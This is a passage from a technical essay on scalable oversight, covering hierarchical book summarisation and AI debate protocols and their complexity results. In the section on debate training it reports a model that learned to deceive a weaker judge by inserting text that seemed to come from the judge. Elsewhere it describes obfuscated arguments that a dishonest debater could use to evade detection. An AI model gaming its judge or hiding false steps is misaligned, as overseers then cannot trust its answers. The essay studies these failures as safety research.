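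Because of this limit, catching up never took the whole turn, unlike in the relay. But 1,320 tokens hold only about ten full-length summaries, which cover about 4,500 words of story. Rereading the whole book up to each passage would have added 15 million tokens, and four times as many for a book twice as long. To keep the number of tokens it read linear in the book's length, the model had to work without most of the earlier story.

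### What the pieces leave out

The effects of decomposition showed in the summaries. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Labellers complained most often that the summaries confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like lists of events.

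A detail from the text has to survive four rounds of summarising to reach the final summary. If each round kept 70% of the important details, only 24% would remain. Whole-book summaries scored well below the individual steps, and Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to errors that accumulate from level to level.

Better summaries at each step would solve only part of the problem. In a mystery, a detail may become important only two hundred pages later. A novel may show growing resentment between two people through remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Labellers could then approve every summary in the tree even though the book's main theme was missing.

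In a small test, the researchers included a question about the book in every step of the tree, so that each summary kept the relevant details. The final summary contained the correct answer for 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But the model had to go through the book again for each question. Thirty questions about our 100,000-word book would take 7,440 calls, compared with 278 using an ordinary summary (248 to write it and 30 to answer the questions from it).

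### When a model can read the whole book

Newer models can read a whole novel at once, without the tree. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 well-known books, both from the full text and from memory. One call now does what used to take 248, but the saving in computation is smaller than that suggests, because a standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones in its input. Reading 133,000 tokens at once takes about 19 times as many comparisons as reading 223 separate inputs of 2,048 tokens, although comparisons are only part of the computation.

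Summaries based on the full text were better overall, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other works, the models often wrote better ones from memory. They evidently have trouble with some long or complex works even when they have the full text.

A model can answer questions as well from well-chosen passages as from the full text. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) tested this with 179 questions about 20 articles. A method that used an article's structure to select passages answered 81.0% correctly, compared with 70.4% for one that ignored the structure. The first method did about as well as giving the model the full article, but used roughly a quarter of the text. With so few questions, a difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The articles were also short enough to fit easily into a model's input, and the system could use each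 question to decide what to look for, which it couldn't do with a request for a summary.

Neither study compares a summary built from pieces with one the same model wrote after reading the whole book. Piecewise methods remain in use for texts too long to read at once, and researchers have changed them in ways that address the losses of 2021. One change is to use larger pieces. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) settled on 4,000 tokens for its 16 novels, partly to keep each piece coherent, a size that would reduce our 223 passages to 34. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) includes a method much like the relay, in which the model carries a single summary through the book and revises it after each piece.

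*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) adds passages from the source whenever the model combines summaries. These passages are about as long as the summaries they accompany. In the tree for our book, they would add at most 34,000 tokens to the text's 133,000, so the model could check a doubtful detail, such as a marriage proposal, against the source with little extra computation.

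Longer inputs have helped the people who judge the results much less. Reading a novel still takes a person about 12 hours. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* used language models as judges, but acknowledged that these models may favour their own summaries and that human experts should check the results. Training on human judgements of whole-book summaries is as expensive as it was in 2021. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to judge each summary against the original text, with a model helping them navigate it, but their models couldn't process enough of the book.

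## Debate: judging one path through the tree

In debate, an opposing model helps labellers check claims about a text too long for them to read. If one model mistakes an invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal, the opposing model could quote the sentence that shows the mistake, and the labeller would have to read only that sentence.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Both see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The models learn by playing against each other many times, as AlphaZero did with Go.

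In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. They don't discuss Bali's beaches unless the outcome depends on them. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Alaska was the wrong answer.

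The possible points and counterpoints about holidays form a huge tree, and the right answer may depend on all of it, but the judge sees only one path. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet a single game between strong players is evidence about which opening was better. The quality of that evidence depends on how well they play. Debate also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. The researchers regard this as an assumption to test in each setting.

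### Catching a false count

A debate about the number of primes below 2^40 takes 40 rounds, whereas the HCH tree for the same count has about 1.1 trillion leaves.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are actually 18. In each round, she has to split the disputed range in half and say how many primes each half contains. The judge checks that her two numbers add up to her previous claim, and Bob chooses which half to examine next.

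| Round | Disputed range | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–63 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | 32–63 |
| 2 | 32–63 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 48–63 |
| 3 | 48–63 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 2 | 56–63 |
| 4 | 56–63 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 56–59 |
| 5 | 56–59 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 56–57 |
| 6 | 56–57 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 57 |

Alice ends up claiming that 57 is prime, but it is 3 × 19, so she loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her numbers have to add up, so at least one half is wrong in every round, and Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If she had said 18 and answered truthfully throughout, Bob would have had no false claim to pursue.

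The judge does six additions and tests one number, whereas the people in the tree test all 64. Each doubling of the range adds one round to the debate but doubles the size of the tree.

However, to choose the half where Alice's count is wrong, Bob has to know how many primes it contains. Counting the primes below 2^40 is easy, since the best algorithm needs only about a million steps, ignoring smaller factors in the running time. Counting those below 2^200 would take about 2^100 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second, while the judge would still have only 200 additions to do and one number to test. If Bob chose halves at random instead, he would find a single false prime hidden below 2^40 about once in 1.1 trillion debates.

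### The PSPACE theorem

As in the theory of HCH, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*. Without a debate, *H* has to answer the question alone, so it can solve only problems in P. If Alice may make one statement, she can offer a proof for *H* to check, which lets debate solve any problem in NP. If Bob may then respond, Alice needs a statement that *H* will accept no matter how he replies. Further turns let the debaters answer each other's objections. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE.

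More exactly, the theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play over polynomially many turns gives the correct answer. The proof uses a textbook result, that every such problem is equivalent to asking whether a formula of this form is true:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

In words, there is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂, and so on, for which *H* accepts. Alice chooses the values that have to exist, such as *x*₀ and *x*₂. Bob chooses the others, and the formula has to hold whatever he picks. Alice always has a move that keeps her winning if the formula is true, and Bob always has one if it is false.

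Such formulas arise from repeatedly halving a computation. Alice claims that there is a state halfway through that connects the beginning to the end. Bob may challenge either half, so her claim has to hold for both. The next round halves the part he challenged, and after 60 rounds a computation of 2^60 steps has shrunk to one step, which the judge can check.

The debaters still have to know what happens in those 2^60 steps, which would take a fast processor 37 years. Irving and colleagues assume the models have unlimited computing power, to show that a weak judge need not limit what the models can learn. The theorem shows this, but the debaters must do the exponential computation instead of the judge. A developer who trains end to end cannot run 2^60 steps either, so this problem is not specific to debate. Whether debate can compete depends on how much more computation debaters need than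 a rival who gives an answer without defending it.

A small experiment in the same paper illustrates how much work debating can take. The judge, a network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random. An honest player and a liar then took turns revealing pixels, with the liar committed in advance to a false digit. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. To choose each pixel, the players simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and used the judge network to evaluate the outcome of each. One six-pixel game therefore took 60,000 evaluations by the judge, which no human could provide. Debaters who face a human judge have to predict the judge's reactions instead, and learning to do so takes part of the computation used to train them.

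### Choosing the best of many options

Debate is sometimes much shallower than amplification. Suppose a city has 1,024 possible tram routes, and a planner can compare any two of them. An amplification tree that splits the list in half at each level has ten levels and needs 1,023 comparisons. In a debate, Alice names a route, Bob names a better one if he can, and the planner compares the two. If Alice names anything but the best route, Bob can win, so with optimal play she names the best.

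Debate still requires a search through the routes, but the models do it. A human overseer might not know which of the other 1,023 routes to ask about, whereas Bob wins by finding the one that exposes Alice's mistake. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage if the part that asks subquestions were also trained against the part that answers them. Even then, iterated amplification has to learn the levels of its tree one after another, while debaters can start on the full question.

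Some questions take many rounds even in debate. The average boiling point of a million molecules depends on all of them, so debaters have to halve the set repeatedly, as they did with the primes, which takes 20 rounds. The judge has to understand which molecules are in each half, and the debaters have to know the average for each.

### Limiting the debaters' work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest model can win with limited computation. The paper considers a task that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, where some steps require human judgement. An example is drafting a long contract, where one misplaced comma can cause serious problems. The debaters predict what a person would say about each step, and the judge can ask a real person.

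The protocol again halves the computation until one step remains. For a task with *T* steps and *S* units of memory, honest debaters need *T* log *T* steps and the judge needs *S* log *T*, if we ignore constant factors. The number of human judgements does not depend on the task's length. With 1,048,576 steps and 1,000 units of memory, a debater needs about 21 million steps and the judge needs 20,000, and a person answers at most one question. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

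Alice carries out the task only once, since she can take all the midpoints from the same run. Bob repeats the disputed part in each round, but that part halves every time, so his total work is at most about twice the task. The factor of log *T* comes from keeping track of the position in memory. The overhead compared with doing the task without a debate therefore grows slowly, from a factor of about 20 for a million steps to about 40 for a trillion.

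This works only if the argument is written out in full, in steps that a person could check. The length of that argument, *T*, may be far greater than the length of the computation that produced the answer. For example, a network might predict a boiling point with a billion multiplications. Alice could write them all down, and Bob could challenge one, but the judge would only find out whether the network had multiplied correctly. To show that the prediction is right, Alice would need an argument from physics or from the data, and perhaps nobody knows a short one.

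Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that powerful AI systems may carry out computations for which no written argument of polynomial length exists. Shah and colleagues raise the same difficulty for oversight in general, since a model may act on statistical patterns that nobody can put into words. The overhead of 20 or 40 applies to tasks that people would already do step by step. The overhead could be enormous when compared with an end-to-end network that has learned a shortcut.

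Human judgements also vary between people. The 2023 paper illustrates this with an example about whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice reviews the research and leaves out one study because she estimates that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

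The number of ratings does not depend on *T*, but it can be very large. It grows with the square of *K*, which measures how strongly small changes in people's judgements affect the conclusion. At *K* = 1, a shift of one percentage point in the judgements moves the probability of the conclusion by at most one point. Even then, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step (192 × 150² × ln 100), though a tighter proof could presumably reduce this a great deal.

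### Cross-examination

A debater who defends only one path can give inconsistent answers on different paths. Suppose Alice says a tram will carry 40,000 passengers a day whenever Bob questions its usefulness, but 10,000 whenever he questions its running costs. Each judge sees only one path, so no judge hears both numbers.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* a remedy called cross-examination, from work at OpenAI in late 2019. Bob may ask a question of a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the current debate, then quote its answer to the judge. The copy can't tell which number would help Alice. This is easy to do with a language model, because developers only have to remove the earlier messages from its input. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that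 a computer can check in exponential time.

It also saves the judge from following an argument from the top. In the example with the row of cells, Alice writes down all 441 distinct values in the 20-step tree, and Bob points to one that is wrong. If that value is in the starting row, the judge looks it up. Otherwise, the judge applies the rule to the three values it depends on. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one value must fail this check. Each debater does only as much work as the copies of Hugh who share a notebook.

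A second protocol in the 2023 paper uses the same idea. The judge needs only the few parts of the transcript relevant to the disputed step, so the judge's work no longer depends on how much memory the task requires.

### How many bits must the judge read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a problem correctly, which they call the problem's debate query complexity. The bits may come from the question or from anything the debaters have written.

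Suppose a circuit of simple gates computes the answer, and each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads this number, then the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3.

For a circuit of 2^40 gates, about 1.1 trillion, the judge reads 40 bits to find the gate and three to check it, which a person could do in a minute. But Alice has to write down 137 gigabytes of gate outputs, and Bob may have to recompute all of them to find a mistake. Doubling the circuit adds one bit for the judge and doubles the work for both debaters.

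Another method resembles the debate about primes. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, until they reach a bit of the question, which the judge can look up. This takes one bit per level of the circuit, plus one, so it suits shallow circuits. For a chain of a million gates it would take about a million bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

The main theorem of the 2026 paper describes everything that a judge can decide with so few queries:

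PSPACE/poly = problems with a debate query complexity of at most O(log *n*).

Here *n* is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that may depend on *n* but not otherwise on the question.

The proof that a logarithmic number of queries is enough starts from an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge. Alice then writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob points to an error. If that computation takes *n*³ gates, a new judge who checks only the disputed gate reads 3 log₂ *n* + 3 bits.

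For the other direction, suppose a judge reads only *a* log₂ *n* bits. Where he looks next may depend on what he has already read, but there are fewer than *n*^*a* places he could ever look. The debaters can skip any round he would never read, so the debate has polynomial length. A list of his possible moves can serve as the hint.

The judge also needs at least log₂ *n* queries if every bit of the question can affect the answer, and choosing them at random saves no more than about three. For a question of a million bits, this minimum is 20. The paper gives around 20 as the number required however complex the problem is, but that is too optimistic in general. If the original judge's computation takes *n*³ gates, the formula gives 63, which is still tiny compared with a million.

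### What it takes to train the debaters

In theory, these results largely solve the problem of human time. If each debate needs one human judgement, training on 100,000 debates requires about as many judgements as OpenAI collected to train its book summarisers. Irving and colleagues suggest reducing the number of human judgements further by training a model to predict the judge's decisions.

The theorems establish much less about the models. The 2026 results again assume debaters with unlimited computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list realistic limits on the debaters as an open problem. The 2023 results put a limit on the computation an honest debater needs to play well, but not on the number of games a network must play in training to learn a good strategy.

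Shah and colleagues expect debate training to be demanding. Models have to learn a game with many turns and an extremely complex range of strategies. They must produce convincing arguments, and understand and refute their opponent's. Judges have a harder task than labellers who rate an answer, because they must weigh opposing arguments, and people have limited patience for this. Developers also can't easily practise on simple tasks, because ordinary human feedback already works well there, and training may never get started on tasks that are too hard for current models.

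Irving and colleagues worry that a network may also need more capacity to defend an answer than to give one, which would leave it weaker than an end-to-end network of the same size. They suggest that looking for counterarguments may make a model better at thinking, which could make debate more competitive. They also suggest that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, but that is a reason to accept a weaker system, and a developer in a close race may not find it persuasive.

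The compute needed after training depends on the version of debate. In the 2018 proposal, a trained model can state its answer without a debate, as a distilled model does in amplification. In the 2023 proposal, the models still debate each new task, although no human takes part, and users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob finds a flaw. Both models therefore have to work through the whole written argument every time.

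In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured some of the computation that training requires. They trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. In one version, a weaker model judged the Gemini model's solutions. In another, the Gemini model also learned to criticise solutions before the judge decided. A third version based rewards on the correct final answers.

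| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct final answers | 77.3% |

Without a critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge, for instance by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge, and its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak, but training took more steps to reach that peak because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. They also had to limit the critic to 150 words because it otherwise won nearly every debate by writing at length.

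Debate thus used more compute than either alternative and recovered about 45% of the gap between them. That is a good result for tasks without known answers, where the alternative that reached 77.3% can't be used. It is little evidence of how debate would perform on deep trees, because the main experiment used one solution and one critique rather than a long descent to a disputed step.

The theorems also assume that the judge is right about that last step, at least on average. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific topics and found that reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Even then, they were much less reliable than the theorems require. Listening to a single model argue for one side didn't help. Weaker AI judges improved in some settings and got worse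 in others, which matters because developers would like to use them to save human time. The debates had only three short turns per side, and the models weren't trained for them, so longer debates or trained debaters might help more.

Even with a perfect judge, Bob must be able to find the false step. In the 2023 protocol, he can find it by repeating Alice's computation. Other arguments may contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) present new protocols designed for this problem.

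## Debate when neither side can find the false step

Bob could expose Alice's false count of the primes below 64 because he could count them himself. In other debates, he may be able to prove that Alice is wrong without being able to say where.

Testing whether a number is prime is a good example. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. To test 15, we calculate 2^14 = 16,384. Dividing this by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, but we still haven't found its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can run more reliable tests of this type almost instantly, even on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers.

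*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a debate about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that it has no prime factors. To support this, she picks a number *X* and says that no factor lies below *X* and none lies above it. Bob runs a primality test and knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to challenge the right one, he has to know which side of *X* a factor is on. If he could do that in every round, he could factor the number. The smaller factor is below 2^1,024, so repeatedly halving the range takes up to 1,024 rounds, and the full tree has about 1.8 × 10^308 leaves.

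Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. She can split a range with almost no computation, but Bob has to solve a problem so hard that encryption systems rely on it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument has a great many steps and neither can find the few that are wrong.

### Why Bob has to search the whole tree

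The judge cannot simply believe Bob's test, because Bob has to defend it with a proof that it works, and Alice can say that the proof contains a mistake she is unable to find. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's has a hidden flaw. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and so is almost every step in Alice's.

The only reliable way to tell the arguments apart is to check enough steps. As with the molecule predictions, 300 random checks will usually be enough if 1% of the leaves are false. If a single leaf out of a million is false, finding it with 95% confidence takes 950,000 checks. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can run that many checks doesn't need a debate. The debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every line.

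They don't think factoring itself would cause much trouble in practice. The proof that the test works is fairly short, so a judge could check all of it, and Bob could argue that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They worry that Alice can construct obfuscated arguments about other subjects, where the arguments look less suspicious.

A debater who has to defend a false claim, *F*, can pick a statement *A* that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then asserts that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true, so is *F*. The first assertion is wrong if *A* is false, and the second is wrong if *A* is true. She can defend each assertion in much the same way with another unsettled statement, which turns two assertions into four, then eight, with exactly one false at every stage. After 20 doublings, there are 1,048,576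 assertions, and neither debater knows which one is false.

### Physics debates between people

Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem while testing debate on people. Debaters who knew physics argued about questions such as what happens to the water level when icebergs with various things inside them melt. The judges were online workers who, to qualify, had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

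Better rules solved several other problems. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice with its air bubble in another, and cross-examination can expose this kind of shift. To stop debaters from wasting rounds, a new rule deducted a few points from a debater's score for choosing the next subquestion. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can recover these points by reaching it, but one who doesn't know may keep losing points and still end up at a true statement.

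Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every statement. Honest arguments also tended to be long and to depend on every step. Two honest arguments they wrote for comparison had about 30 statements each with less than half the tree filled in. The largest disagreement at the leaves was between about 100% and 96% confidence. If each of 30 independent steps has a 96% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being right. A judge who knows little physics would therefore have to distinguish near-certainty from 96% confidence at every step.

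The evidence from these debates is limited. Barnes told Filan (2021) that the team had constructed and looked over a number of such arguments, but hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works or systematically asked other physicists to find the flaws. Irving said in 2025 that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

If the problem is general, debate can do much less than the PSPACE theorem suggests, because real debaters don't have unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what lies in MA, a class like NP except that the computer checking the proof can also make random choices. Debate could still check arguments too long for a person to read, but those arguments might have to be short compared with the computation used in training.

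A network trained end to end can reach an answer without putting its reasons into an argument. If the only argument a layperson could follow is long and unlike how the network reached the answer, the network may not be able to find errors in it. Barnes said in the comments that amplification has an equivalent problem. A decomposition may contain subquestions that the model can't answer, and telling such a decomposition from a good one may require unpacking the whole tree.

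### Estimating where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. He only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The computer draws an answer at random with this probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
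2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. The computer uses these to draw an answer to each one, and combines the answers by an agreed rule. If the result departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses the same amount. If it departs in the other direction, she loses.
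4. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and the debate continues from there for higher stakes.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the payoff depends on how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

Suppose Alice claims that none of 1,000 candidates is a factor of a number, though both debaters know that exactly one is. She divides the candidates into ten groups and claims that none of the groups contains a factor. Bob gives her overall claim a probability of zero and each group a 90% chance of containing no factor. He can't treat the groups as independent, because then the probability that all ten contain no factor would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, instead of zero. He has to say that if the first nine groups contain no factor, the tenth certainly does.

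Alice doesn't know which group to choose. She picks one and divides it into ten, and Bob gives each smaller group a 99% chance of not containing a factor. In the last round, he gives a single number a 99.9% chance of not being a factor. If Alice bets that this is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so she gains nothing on average, and Bob has defended himself against an obfuscated argument without finding the factor.

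The protocol also has to protect an honest Alice, because Bob could deny a true conclusion by spreading his denial over so many subclaims that each of his estimates is only slightly wrong. How well this works depends on the argument's sensitivity, ρ. If Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability he implies for the conclusion is within ρε of the truth, so an argument with low sensitivity is stable.

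With ρ = 4, denying a conclusion that is certainly true requires an error of at least 25 percentage points on some subclaim. If Bob tries to justify that estimate, he must be at least 6.25 points off at the next level, and about 1.6 points off at the one after that. The errors can shrink by a factor of four in each round, so the stakes grow by the same factor. Bob loses in a later round whatever he gains by shifting his estimates, and on average he loses more than he gains by denying the truth.

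### How much computation the estimator needs

For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can keep her from profiting much from false answers, and the size of the circuit he needs is at most

O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²).

Here *q* is the number of subclaims at each step, *n* is the length of the question in bits, *d* is the depth of the tree, and η is how much Alice's average payoff may exceed what her correct answers earn her. The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor. Every gate in the circuit may also call Alice's model, so Bob's computation is measured relative to hers.

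The factor 2^(3*q*) arises because subclaims can depend on one another, as the ten groups of candidates did. Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers, and there are 2^*q* combinations for *q* subclaims. The factor is 32,768 for five subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 2.5 × 10^89 for 99. The theorem keeps *q* constant as the questions get longer, because Bob's computation would grow exponentially if *q* grew in proportion to *n*.

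Deep trees also require very precise estimates. An honest Alice can count on an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1), so Bob must keep her gains from dishonesty to a fraction of that. To keep wrong answers below about 5ε of all questions, the proof sets η = ε/ρ^(*d*+1). The bound has η² in its denominator, so it grows in proportion to ρ^(2(*d*+1)).

For example, suppose a question of 1,000 bits has a tree of depth 3, with five subclaims at each step and ρ = 2. If at most about 5% of answers may be wrong, the formula gives a bound of roughly 4 × 10^15, although the tree has only 125 leaves. The tree becomes larger than the bound only at about 180 levels, when both exceed 10^125. Bob may need far less computation than the proof allows, but the theorem gives developers no reason to expect a saving on trees of ordinary size. The bound can grow more slowly than a full search only if ρ² is smaller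 than *q*.

The researchers corrected their results in July 2026. The 2025 version assumed that errors shrink at each level up the tree, so an error of less than ε in each probability would change the conclusion by less than half of ε. It measured the probability of each subclaim given the answers already drawn, which left out errors that occur together. Suppose 99 subclaims are all true, but Bob says there is a 1% chance that all of them are false. Each estimate and the conclusion are then off by one percentage point. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability and allows errors to grow by ρ at every level. The necessary precision used to depend on the length of the question, as ε/*n*, and now depends on ρ and *d*. The exponent in the bound on Bob's circuit also rose from 2*q* to 3*q*.

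The formula doesn't include the compute needed to find Bob's strategy. The proof builds that strategy through a series of improvements, each of which requires knowing the correct answers, and computing those could take exponential time. In practice, training would have to find a good enough strategy. Bob's best strategy also depends on Alice's, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, which adds to the training compute.

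Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said prover-estimator debate doesn't solve her original examples. Her difficulty was that a judge who avoids being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated also rejects honest arguments that are long and fragile. The protocol guarantees a reward to an honest Alice only if she has a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims. Barnes conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

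### Rejecting fragile arguments

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 works for the same stable arguments but gives Bob a much easier job. Alice splits a claim and states her answer to each subclaim. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues. At the bottom of the tree, a person judges one claim, and Alice loses if her answer to it is wrong.

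One example concerns 99 published papers. Everyone agrees beforehand to accept a conclusion if a majority of the papers are correct and support it. Alice claims that 66 of them are and do. If the papers don't meet the agreed standard, at most 49 are correct and support the conclusion, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that it is false is at least 17/66, or about 26%. The sensitivity is the reciprocal, 66/17, or about 4.

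The same calculation gives very different results if Alice claims more or less support.

| Papers Alice says support the conclusion | False claims needed to overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

For other rules, Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. Any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. Bob looks for the weights with the smallest possible sum, and this sum is ρ:

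ρ = min Σ *t*ᵢ, where Σ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion.

He then picks each subclaim with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, every weight is 1/17. Mathematicians call ρ fractional block sensitivity, and it is the same ρ as in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate. Bob can calculate it from the rule and Alice's answers, without knowing anything about the papers.

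With three levels of this type, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If ρ is 4, Bob reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. If the debaters repeat the debate 191 times, he will catch a false conclusion at least 95% of the time. In general, the protocol needs on the order of ρ^*d* log *n* repetitions. The log *n* factor reduces the chance of missing an error as questions get longer.

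People therefore make 191 judgements instead of 970,299. The models' work falls by a smaller factor, because Alice has to answer 99 subclaims at each of three levels. If she starts afresh in each repetition, she answers 56,727 in total, about a seventeenth of the questions in the full tree. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol, would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree. For arguments of this type, the new protocol needs more human judgements but much less model computation.

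The saving disappears if every subclaim has to be true. One false claim breaks a chain of 99, so Bob has to give each claim a weight of 1, and ρ = *q* = 99. At depth 3, ρ^*d* is again 970,299. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 has this form, with two subclaims at each of up to 1,024 levels. A judge with a limited budget can be safe from it only by rejecting it.

An honest Alice will also lose if her best argument is a long chain. Mathematical proofs and computer programs often depend on every step, and a tram forecast may depend on a single estimate of population growth. The hope behind prover-estimator debate is that problems can be divided. Alice would have to supply machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims, and debate would handle claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. It is not yet known whether most important questions can be divided this way.

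Li and colleagues also offer stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate does. Their guarantees hold for every question, not just on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Bob's calculation could still be difficult for a complicated rule, since up to 2^*q* sets of errors might overturn the conclusion, but symmetry makes it easy for a majority vote.

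### Why fewer checks would not be enough

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who may look at the whole tree, talk to Alice, and consult human judgement *m* times, in any order. If sensitivity is at least ρ at every junction, the checker needs on the order of ρ^*d* judgements.

Suppose Alice's conclusion is true in one world but false in another, where people would judge a few of the leaves differently. At the top of the tree, several sets of subclaims could overturn the conclusion. When ρ is high, these sets overlap so little that at least one of them receives no more than 1/ρ of the checker's attention. By the same argument, each subclaim in that set could be overturned by a set of smaller claims that receives at most 1/ρ of the attention given to the subclaim. Repeating this for *d* levels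 gives a set of leaves that the checker consults with a probability of at most *m*/ρ^*d*. If the two worlds differ only in those leaves, the checker usually can't tell them apart.

The checker needs at least 0.9ρ^*d* judgements to be right at least 95% of the time in both worlds. For the three levels of papers, with ρ = 4, this is 58. The protocol uses 191 repetitions, about three times this lower bound.

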